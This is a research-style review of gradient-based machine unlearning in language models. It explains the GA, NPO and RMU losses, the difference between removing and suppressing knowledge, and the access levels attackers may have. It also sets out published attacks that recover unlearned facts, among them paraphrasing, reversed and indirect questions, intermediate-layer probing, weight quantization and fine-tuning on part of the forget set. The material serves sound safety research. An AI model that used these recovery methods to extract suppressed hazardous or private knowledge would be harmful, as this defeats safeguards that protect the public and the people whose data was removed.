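# Which harmful knowledge gradient-based unlearning can protect in language models, and against which attackers

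## What gradient-based unlearning does and what an attacker may have

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose something it has learned without training a new model from scratch. In a large language model, this might be a private person's home address, the text of a novel, or the laboratory know-how behind a biological weapon. Gradient-based unlearning uses the same procedure that trained the model. Training software measures the model's error on some text (the loss), calculates how each of the model's billions of weights contributes to that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Unlearning software does the same calculation on the text to forget, but adjusts the weights in the opposite direction or toward some other target that leaves the model unable to answer.

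How well gradient-based unlearning protects a piece of knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge and on what the attacker can do. An attacker with a copy of the weights can do much more than one who can only type questions into a chat window.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model learns facts by training to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. After enough sentences about one person, it can predict well only by supplying that person's birth year. It has then learned a factual association, a stored link between a subject (the person), a relation (birth year) and an answer (the year).

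Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in a small model that they trained on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers tested the model only on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a memorized sentence. The model first learned general statistics, such as which universities are common. Its error then stopped falling for a long period, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was building the mechanism it would later use to look up facts. It then began to connect particular people with particular details. The plateau disappeared when the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed it.

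In the account that Zucchet and colleagues draw from earlier work, the lookup begins when an early attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, gathers the pieces of the name into one place. Feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own, then act as a table that maps the name to the person's details. A late attention layer picks out the detail needed to continue the sentence. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) had already proposed that the table is in the middle layers, and tested this by rewriting the weights of one such layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

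Removing a fact precisely is harder than its rough location in the model suggests. A model learns a common fact through many small changes to its weights. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining. Each exposure raised a fact's probability a little, and the gain faded unless the fact was repeated. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on invented facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each equal gain required more repetitions than the last.

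The wording of the training text also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated statement of a fact with training on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications of the same fact. After the repetitive training, accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, so the model often had roughly the right answer but could not state it properly. Varied training cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. A model that has learned a fact from varied text can answer questions about it in many forms, and a forget set that contains only one of those forms may miss the rest.

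### Why developers do not just retrain

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the field's original motive to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies delete their personal data. Researchers often interpret that right as covering models trained on the data, though this is still disputed. Nobody knows how to find and delete one document's effect on a model's weights the way a company can delete a row from a database. The company can instead remove the document from the training data and train a new model. The field calls this the "gold standard", but it throws away everything spent on the old model, and thousands of people might request deletion at different times.

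The other motive is preventing misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argued that a model without the hazardous knowledge would be safer even after a jailbreak, because there would be no such knowledge to extract. Data filtering has the same aim, but it works by keeping hazardous documents out of pretraining, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

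Retraining is an imperfect standard. Bogen and colleagues note that a company can delete every document containing a phone number, and the retrained model might still produce the number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise the more serious concern that a model may lose a particular chemical synthesis route and then reconstruct it from the harmless chemistry it kept. They consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, because the developer then targets identifiable data points rather than a capability.

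### The loss functions

Every method below needs a forget set, $D_F$, and most also use a retain set, $D_R$, of text on which the model should perform as well as before. We write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over one of the sets.

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest of these methods. It minimizes

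$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Ordinary training minimizes the same expression with a minus sign in front. Without the minus sign, each step lowers the answer's probability. In their survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that these steps move the weights along a new path, rather than running training backwards as hoped, and leave the model's internal representations largely intact.

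Gradient difference adds a counterweight. In the form that Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ are the ordinary prediction losses on the two sets and $\alpha$ is a number that says how much the retain set counts. The first term pushes the model away from the forget set while the second keeps training it on everything else. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives gradient ascent again.

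Gradient ascent on its own tends to destroy the model. A model computes an answer's probability $p$ from a raw score, the logit. Ordinary training pushes the right answer's logit up with a force of $1 - p$, which shrinks as the model learns the answer. Gradient ascent pushes the logit down with the same force, which therefore grows as the answer is removed, from 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ to 0.999 at $p = 0.001$. The push is strongest when the answer is almost gone, and it never stops. The damage spreads because the weights that produce a fact such as a birth year also help to produce grammar and every other fact.

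Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed NPO as a fix. Let $r$ be the answer's probability relative to the original model, whose probabilities are $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right].$$

The developer picks $\beta$, a positive number. As $r$ goes to zero, this loss settles at zero, whereas the gradient-ascent loss falls without limit. The gradient of NPO turns out to be the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied, example by example, by a weight:

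$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods have equally large gradients at the start, because $r = 1$ and so $w = 1$. If the answer is ten tokens long and each token has fallen to $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, of its old probability, the whole answer has fallen to $r = e^{-20}$, about one part in 485 million. Then $r^{0.1} = e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, and the weight is $w = 0.271 / 1.135$, or about 0.24.

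| Answer's relative probability $r$ | Gradient ascent weight | NPO weight ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $e^{-10}$ | 1 | 0.54 |
| $e^{-20}$ | 1 | 0.24 |
| $e^{-50}$ | 1 | 0.013 |

NPO therefore slows gradient ascent, though fairly gently at this setting. A larger $\beta$ slows it sooner, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows roughly linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

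Zhang and colleagues showed this difference in real models using TOFU, a test in which a model learns about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers on each, and then has to forget some of them. When the task was to forget two authors, gradient ascent came closest at its sixth step to matching a model that had never seen them, then deteriorated fast. With further training, the model's usefulness fell to zero and its output was gibberish. Stopping early could prevent this, but the best time to stop varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern. Of the methods they tried, only NPO with a retain term produced a model that forgot 20 authors, kept most of its general ability, and still resembled a model never trained on those authors, according to their statistical test.

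TOFU is an easy test, though. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on hazardous biology. Models trained with the family of methods that includes NPO still produced strings of repeated odd tokens and lost a great deal of general knowledge. NPO slows the collapse but doesn't rule it out.

RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced, leaves the answer's probability alone and works on the model's insides. At each layer the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the same in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimizes

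$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x} \left\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \right\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_R}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x} \left\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \right\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $x$ is a whole text, $n_x$ is its number of tokens, $u$ is a random unit vector, $c$ sets how far to push activations along it, and $\alpha$ again weights the retain set. The double bars measure distance. The first term pushes the activations on forget texts toward the single point $c\,u$, and the second keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. Li and colleagues' explanation is that later layers have difficulty processing oversized activations from an early layer.

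The random direction has to stay the same throughout training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond forgetting* that two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If the direction changed at every step, the pushes would not add up in any one direction, and the activations would stay aligned with the original model's. The direction doesn't have to be random, though. When the same researchers steered activations on forget texts toward a direction associated with truthfulness, hazardous answers fell nearly as much as with a random direction.

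*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits the first term into the distance between the average activation and the target, plus the spread of the activations around their average. The term reaches zero only if every forget token has the same activation, in which case forget texts cannot be distinguished by the later layers. Forgetting does not strictly require this, because activations could still differ as long as the differences carried no information about the next token.

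Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. Every other layer keeps its original weights, so anything stored there about the forgotten topic is still in the model file.

### Removal and suppression

A model can stop giving an answer because the information has been removed from its weights, or because it has been suppressed, meaning that the weights still contain it but ordinary questions don't bring it out. The two cases can look identical from the outside.

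Deeb and Roger turned removal into a formal test. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The unlearning removes the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two worlds differ only in the year the organization was founded. In each, a developer trains a model on that world's text and then unlearns the fact. An investigator with unlimited time gets the weights from one world and must say which world they came from. If the fact is gone, the investigator can do no better than chance. Some information survived if anything in the weights improves those odds, even a pattern that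 no prompt would ever expose.

The test is deliberately harsh, so Deeb and Roger restrict it to facts that one cannot work out from general knowledge. An unlearning method should not have to erase the fact that the WHO is not a million years old, for example, because anyone can guess it. Nobody can run the test directly, because that would mean pretraining a large model in a counterfactual world. Researchers instead attack the unlearned model to try to recover the facts. An attack that recovers the answer proves that the knowledge was only suppressed, provided the attacker's own data could not have taught the answer. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a different attack might have worked.

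Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, describe the same distinction using decoders, procedures that read an answer off the model's internal representation. One decoder may do badly while another does better, in which case the information was only hidden. Removal is complete only if no decoder can beat a guess based on how common each answer is. They also warn that a model with no information about a particular set of excluded documents may still have learned a lot about the subject from other sources, and that even when no information about the subject remains, it is still an open question how fast an attacker could teach the knowledge back.

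Under a rival standard, the unlearned model should match one trained without the forget set. Zhang and colleagues aim for this, and Shankar and colleagues call only this "true forgetting", ranking a weakened internal representation below it and suppressed behaviour lowest. The two standards agree on an isolated fact if the forget set contains every mention of it. They disagree when the model can infer the fact from the remaining data, because a retrained model can then still answer, which meets the retraining standard but fails the other. The retraining standard seems about right for a privacy request, but it is too lenient for a pathogen, because the danger is that the model can help, however it acquired the knowledge.

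None of the four losses directly optimizes for either standard. Each makes an answer less likely or scrambles activations, and Bogen and colleagues classify such methods as suppression from the start. In their survey, Shankar and colleagues found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting among the families they covered.

### Kinds of knowledge

Much of the confusion about whether unlearning works comes from researchers testing it on different things.

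The simplest case is an isolated fact, such as a birth year or the founding date of the WHO, that can't be inferred from anything else in the model's training data. The mutual-information test fits this case best. Facts added by fine-tuning can look the same, but the model learns them differently. Examples are the facts about TOFU's fictitious authors and the random names and birthdays that Deeb and Roger generated. Experimenters like such facts because they control all the training text that contains them. But a fact learned briefly at the end of training may be stored differently in the weights from one repeated throughout pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly corrupted what it had stored about the old ones.

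Some facts also follow from others. If a model retains the facts that Anna was born in 1950 and that Ben is three years younger, deleting Ben's birth year achieves little. Bogen and colleagues describe a subtler case. A user supplies a few public details about someone, and the model uses patterns learned from data about similar people to infer something about that person's health that no document in its training data stated.

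This problem is larger for a whole technical field, because the developer cannot list every fact to forget. WMDP, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, because publishing the dangerous information itself would have defeated the purpose. For biology, Li and colleagues used a collection of research papers as the forget set, and hoped the model would also lose the ability to answer questions that had not been used in unlearning.

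Zucchet and colleagues distinguish memorized text, such as the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France," from knowledge of the fact it states. A publisher who objects to a model reciting a novel doesn't mind the model knowing the plot. For this reason, Shankar and colleagues treat copyright as the one category where suppression is enough. That seems right for a model that people can use only through a chat window, but it is less obvious for one whose weights anyone can download.

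Unlike a fact, a skill such as writing working code has no single answer to serve as $Y$. Deeb and Roger say that their method does not cover skills. It shows an attacker some of the forgotten facts and checks whether the others come back, but practising one part of a skill like programming also improves the rest. Deeb and Roger filtered skill-based questions out of WMDP for the same reason.

Leaving out skills would omit the hard part of the question, though, because much of what worries people about AI and hacking is skill. WMDP's cybersecurity section, for example, includes questions that require reasoning about source code and interpreting binary files. Deleting every fact about known software flaws would not make a model much safer if it could still find new ones. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, therefore tested both facts and skills, using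 factual recall and the ability to write Perl programs as harmless stand-ins for what a company might want to remove before releasing a model's weights.

### What the attacker has

The weakest attacker has black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the text the model returns. For example, a chatbot subscriber who wants a stranger's home address might ask for it as a plain question, then as a blank to fill in, then as a multiple-choice item. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes this kind of attacker, who doesn't use automated search to find prompts, and calls the assumption very weak. Some services also return the model's scores for each possible next token. Li and colleagues give their attacker those scores, which can show that the model still ranks the right answer above the wrong ones even when it never writes that answer.

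Hosted fine-tuning access also lets an attacker change the model. A business customer uploads a file of examples, the developer's service trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer queries that copy without holding the weights. Because the training happens on the developer's service, the developer can screen the file and can also, as Li and colleagues suggest, run the unlearning again on the customized copy before serving it.

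Once a developer publishes the weights, that oversight ends. White-box access comes in two forms, and the milder one is reading the model's activations without changing the model. For example, an attacker can download the model, run it on questions it should no longer be able to answer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to pick the right answer from the activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes can miss information that is in the weights but does not appear in the activations for that input.

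The strongest attacker downloads the model and fine-tunes it on a few rented graphics processors for as long as the money lasts, with nobody checking the data. The useful measure against this attacker is tamper resistance, which is how much work it takes to recover the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues define it as the number of training updates before the loss on the attacker's chosen data falls below a set level. They insist on specifying the attack in detail (which weights it may change, which optimizer, what step size), because a defence that holds against one attack may fail against another.

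Attackers also differ in the data they have. An attacker with any of these kinds of access may hold part of the forget set, or text related to it. For example, a former hospital clerk might have kept four-fifths of a set of patient records and want the rest. Deeb and Roger test a similar case, giving the attacker four of five parts of the forgotten facts and testing on the fifth. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) likewise gives its white-box attacker the unlearned weights and a small piece of the forget set, but not the original model or any earlier checkpoint. Shankar and colleagues include partial data in a "gray-box" level between black-box and white-box. This conflates two separate resources, since fine-tuning a model requires both training data and a way to change the weights, and a person can easily have one without the other.

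Data helps even an attacker who can only prompt the model. Bogen and colleagues cite work on "ununlearning", in which a user puts pieces of the unlearned material into the prompt and the model reasons from them, behaving as though the unlearning had never happened.

How hard it is to get such data depends on the kind of knowledge. Data about a private fact may be very hard to get, and an attacker who has the whole forget set already has the secret. Data on hazardous biology is easy to get. Li and colleagues assembled their forget set from papers in PubMed, a public index of medical research that an attacker can also search.

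## Single facts: rephrased, reversed and inferred

An isolated fact should be the easiest kind of knowledge to unlearn, because the developer knows exactly which answer to remove. But a forget set can include only some of the questions that lead to that answer, and an attacker can ask the others.

### Twenty guesses

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* on older models, mainly GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. They took 587 facts that GPT-J could state, each with a one-token answer, such as a country's name. They deleted these facts one at a time and tried to recover each one.

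The attacker in these tests could make more than one guess. Some procedure run on the model produces a set of $B$ candidate answers, and the attack succeeds if the right answer is anywhere in the set. Let $y_i$ be the answer to deleted fact $i$, and $C_i$ the set of candidates for it. Over $N$ deleted facts, the success rate is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i],$$

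where $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the answer is in the set and zero if it isn't.

Earlier researchers counted an attack as successful only if it got the answer with a single guess. Patil and colleagues describe three situations in which this definition is too narrow. A thief who needs a password can try candidates until the account opens. A harasser with several possible email addresses for someone can write to all of them without learning which is right. A person who has asked a company to delete their work address would be unlikely to accept that it was gone if a known procedure reliably listed it among twenty others. In the last case, the "attacker" is the data owner or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants to show that others could find it.

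The best attack on GPT-J recovered 38% of the deleted facts when allowed 20 candidate answers. It required white-box access and relied on how a model builds up its answer over many layers. A model normally applies the matrix that turns activations into token scores only after the last layer. Anyone with the weights can also apply it after an earlier layer, to see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Patil and colleagues often saw the deleted answer rise in the ranking in the middle layers, then fall before the last one. One attack collected the top four tokens from each of five layers, and another collected the tokens whose probability rose most between consecutive layers. The two did about equally well.

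In the simpler black-box attack, a second language model wrote four paraphrases of the question, and the attacker sampled five answers to each paraphrase. This recovered 29% of the facts.

Some of these successes may be luck, since a model that never learned a person's country of origin can still list twenty likely ones. But the best attack succeeded 18% of the time with a single guess, so luck can hardly explain all of them. With twenty guesses allowed, the standard would be useless for facts with very few possible answers, such as a blood type, because the guesses would cover every possibility.

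Patil and colleagues' best defence against the white-box attacks flattened the rankings at the intermediate layers as well as the final one, so that no token stood out. It cut the stronger attack's success rate from 38% to 2.4%, but the paraphrasing attack still recovered 28%. To defend against paraphrasing, they deleted each fact under five paraphrases of the question as well as the original wording, but the attack still recovered 29%. This defence worked only when the attacker used exactly the paraphrases in the training set. More aggressive edits made the attack less successful but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by about 28 percentage points.

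The defence can stop an attacker who can see inside the model but fail against one who can only type prompts, because it protects a prompt rather than a fact. The edit changes what the model does with the activations that one particular wording produces. Both white-box attacks used that wording, so the defence stopped them. A paraphrase produces somewhat different activations, and if the edit doesn't affect those, the model retrieves the answer as it did before.

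The 2.4% figure therefore measures two particular attacks, and is weak evidence of what someone with the weights could do. That person could also paraphrase, and would recover at least the same 28%.

Traces in the intermediate layers remain a research problem in 2026. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) define the leak as how well the best possible recovery procedure could read the secret from a model's activations. Because nobody knows what that procedure is, they train against three measurable substitutes. An attack that the substitutes don't capture could still recover the secret.

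Most of Patil and colleagues' results come from methods that are only partly gradient-based. Their main methods were ROME, which earlier researchers had used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, and MEMIT. ROME uses a gradient search to find an internal vector that would produce the desired output, but then computes the weight change with a formula. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers.

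They also tried ordinary gradient training on a single weight matrix, with a limit on how far the weights could move. When they used it to lower the answer's probability, which is close to gradient ascent, it did worse than ROME with the same aim. One white-box attack recovered 93% of the facts after gradient training and 25% after ROME, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 27 points with gradient training and 9 with ROME. The layer-flattening defence failed completely with gradient training, because the training left the model practically unchanged.

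However, adding paraphrases to the gradient training cut the paraphrasing attack's success rate from 29% to 13%, while damage to neighbouring facts stayed the same. So the finding that training on paraphrases doesn't help applies to ROME and MEMIT, but may not apply to gradient-based unlearning.

### Reversed and indirect questions

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the best recent evidence on how much the training questions matter. They wrote down 25 facts about each of four real topics (the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship) and asked about every fact in three ways. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reversed question supplies the answer and asks for the topic, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart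 73 seconds after liftoff?" An indirect question leaves out the name, so the model has to infer the topic from a description, such as the disaster of January 1986.

Each question was also written as ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. One language model wrote the training versions and another wrote the test versions, so that the unlearned model could not pass by recognizing a style. The indirect questions appeared only in the test. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of its questions. This is a much stricter standard than average accuracy, which most benchmarks report.

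The table gives the percentage of Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, still revealed. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method.

| Method and training questions | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference, direct only | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Gradient difference, direct and reversed | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
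| NPO, direct only | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| NPO, direct and reversed | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| RMU, direct only | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU, direct and reversed | 8 | 68 | 96 | 100 |
| JensUn++, direct only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| JensUn++, direct and reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training on direct questions alone, NPO looked fairly successful, but reversed questions still recovered 92% of the facts. This makes sense because minimizing the loss on the direct question lowers the probability of "73" after a question about the Challenger, but does not specifically target the probability of "Challenger" after a question about 73 seconds.

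Adding reversed questions to the training set fixed this for NPO and also reduced the leak through indirect questions, which the model had never seen in training. The second training set also had better retain questions, including ones about the shuttle's earlier flights, so the reversed questions may not account for the whole improvement. The retain questions clearly mattered for gradient difference. With that method, the model's accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep fell from 51% to 24% with the first training set, but only to 45% with the second.

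RMU failed either way. After the direct-only training, the model reacted to every capitalized "Challenger", even in questions unrelated to the disaster, but not to "challenger" in lower case. It had apparently learned to scramble its activations in response to a certain word, so questions without that word didn't trigger the scrambling. Stronger training didn't solve the problem. At the highest learning rate that Peleg and colleagues tried, the model's score on a four-option general-knowledge test fell to 23.5%, roughly chance, and it still revealed 76% of the Challenger facts.

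The Challenger results somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Peleg and colleagues tuned the settings on that topic. When they unlearned all four topics one after another with NPO, the Llama model still revealed 29% of the facts and a Mistral model of similar size revealed 36%. With JensUn++, each model revealed 3%. Questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks raised the share of facts revealed by at most two percentage points for any method.

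Against an attacker who can only ask questions, 3% is a strong result. But JensUn++ achieves this by training the model to refuse by saying that it can't verify the information, and to switch to this refusal even after it has started to give the answer. Without the second part, 48% of the Challenger facts came out, although the training loss had fallen almost to zero. This looks like very thorough suppression rather than removal, especially as 16% of the Challenger facts came back after further training on only retain questions.

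Questions that avoid a name are also a problem when the developer wants the model to forget a whole person. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested what Llama-3.1-8B knew about real people with indirect prompts, such as aliases, descriptions and relationships. These prompts succeeded 64% of the time before unlearning. After unlearning with an existing method, ReGLU, the model named the person in under 2% of ordinary prompts, but the indirect prompts succeeded 72% of the time.

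Recovery was 75% for SimNPO, a variant of NPO, but this is weaker evidence of a hidden leak because the model had barely forgotten anything and still named the person in 73% of ordinary prompts. Mahmood and colleagues' own method looks for the direction in the activations that corresponds to a person and trains the model to suppress it. This reduced recovery to 20%, but they had not tuned the competing methods to resist such probes, so the comparison favours theirs.

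### The deleted fact as a hidden step

A question can also depend on a deleted fact without asking for it. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and an attacker asks on which continent he held citizenship. Unless the model guesses, it has to use the deleted fact to answer "Europe".

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark of questions like this from facts in Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, covering six patterns of reasoning. Some questions require following a chain from one fact to the next, as in the citizenship example. Others require applying a general rule to a case, reasoning backwards from a consequence that didn't happen, or eliminating all the alternatives but one. Qian and colleagues report how much of the original model's accuracy each unlearning method removed, so a low number means a large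 leak.

Methods that directly lower the probability of the answers worked least well on elimination questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent removed 72% of the accuracy on direct questions but only 33% on elimination questions, and NPO removed 72% and 31%. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model, NPO removed 59% and 16%. RMU showed the opposite pattern on the Llama model, removing 81% of the accuracy on elimination questions but only 22% on direct questions and 7% on questions that apply a rule. Chain questions, which most earlier benchmarks relied on, often revealed no more than direct ones, and after gradient ascent on the Llama model they were harder to answer.

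These numbers probably overstate how much knowledge survived. An elimination question narrows the options, and there are only a few continents, so a model that had lost the fact would still guess some answers correctly.

Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the answers that the unlearned models had stopped giving. One way was to sample answers at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely word. For gradient ascent on the Llama model, this recovered 42% of the direct answers and 56% of the multi-step ones. An attacker with the weights could recover more, 86% and 89%, by rounding the weights to lower precision, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware. They draw on the explanation that unlearning changes the weights very little, to avoid damaging the model, and that rounding can wipe out such small changes.

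PALU, a method that intervenes mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, resisted recovery well on the Llama model. It also halved the model's score on a reasoning test.

### Facts that follow from other facts

In all the cases so far, the attacker succeeds because the deleted fact is still in the weights. A perfect unlearning method would stop these attacks, but it would not stop an attacker who can infer the fact from other facts the model keeps, such as Ben's birth year from Anna's.

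Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with an invented family. A developer completely removes from a model the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt. An attacker then asks who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, and the model outputs Xavier both times. Since Camila is married to Wyatt's father, she is probably his mother. This isn't certain, because Xavier might have married twice, but it is more than reliable enough for an attacker who has twenty guesses.

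The developer might respond by deleting the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier. But the model also stores the reverse, that Xavier's child is Wyatt, so the developer has to delete that too. Suppose Wyatt also has a sister, Rose, and the model stores the fact that Rose's mother is Camila. The attacker can then infer the answer from the facts about Rose, without mentioning Xavier. The developer has to delete one of these facts as well, and that fact may itself follow from others.

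Wu and colleagues put this into a definition. Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knows, $R$ a set of rules such as "a father's wife is the mother", and $U$ the facts that unlearning removes. Write $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ for everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. The unlearning protects a fact $k$ only if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

Deleting $k$ alone satisfies this condition only when nothing else implies $k$. The developer can usually satisfy it in more than one way, because each route to $k$ can be broken at any of its steps. In Wu and colleagues' data, protecting one fact could require deleting more than ten.

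To test existing methods, they taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details about 100 fictitious people, then tried to protect 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent removed the target fact alone with little damage. Removing the supporting facts too was more destructive. On Llama-3-8B, the largest model, gradient ascent and NPO could remove 80% of the facts that needed deleting only by losing about a quarter of everything else the model had learned. The losses were heavier among other family relationships than among birthplaces and jobs. Even 80% is a lenient threshold, because an attacker can still derive the answer if one necessary deletion is missing.

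Those models are old, and the family was invented. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used two much larger recent models and knowledge they already had, the relationships between Harry Potter characters. A model that has unlearned the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, which implies it.

The method first searches the model for chains of facts that support the target. It then looks for the set of facts that would break every chain if deleted and in which the model has the least total confidence. Computer scientists call this a minimum cut problem.

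The next table compares this with two simpler policies on 100 target facts, using NPO for unlearning. A score of 1 for broken chains means the model got at least one fact wrong on every supporting chain. If it still gets every fact on a chain right, the score depends on how far its confidence in the weakest fact has dropped. The other columns show the share of nearby facts, outside the supporting chains, for which the model's answer stayed the same.

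| Facts deleted | Chains broken, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby answers unchanged, Qwen3.5-27B | Chains broken, Gemma4-31B | Nearby answers unchanged, Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

The perfect score on Gemma is worthless because the supporting chains broke along with the model's other abilities. The model no longer answered questions about nearby facts as it had before, and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero. The minimum cut avoids this damage, but on Gemma it leaves many of the chains at least partly usable. On Qwen, deleting only the targets already broke most of the chains, perhaps because one target among 100 related facts often helps to support another. Deleting the targets did not have this effect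 when Wang and colleagues trained a small set of add-on weights instead of the whole model. With NPO, the score in that setup fell below zero, which means that the model became more confident about the supporting facts.

The cut also gets less effective as the number of targets grows, and a company might face thousands of deletion requests. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search missed more of the supporting chains for the additional targets.

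The minimum cut also assumes that the attacker gets every step from the model, a problem that a better search would not solve. In the invented family, a developer might break the route through Xavier by deleting the marriage and keeping the fact that he is Wyatt's father. But marriages are often public record. An attacker who looks this one up needs only one answer from the model, to a question that seems unrelated to Camila. To protect her, the developer would have to choose the cut according to what an attacker can find elsewhere, and the model's confidence in a fact is very little help in judging whether it can be found.

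## Facts learned in pretraining and facts added later

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning against an attacker who had the model's weights and part of the forget set, and found that the outcome depended on how the model had originally learned the facts. Such an attacker can retrain the model, while one who can only type questions has to find a wording that the unlearning missed.

### Retraining on four fifths of the facts

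In this October 2024 experiment, Deeb and Roger divided each forget set into five parts of 157 questions and unlearned all five. The attacker then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the questions and answers from four parts and tested it on the fifth.

The facts in the fifth part can't be inferred from the others. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help to work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. If training on the first date brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights. This could happen if unlearning gives the model a general tendency not to give a certain kind of answer, because training on some of the questions would then weaken that tendency for all of them.

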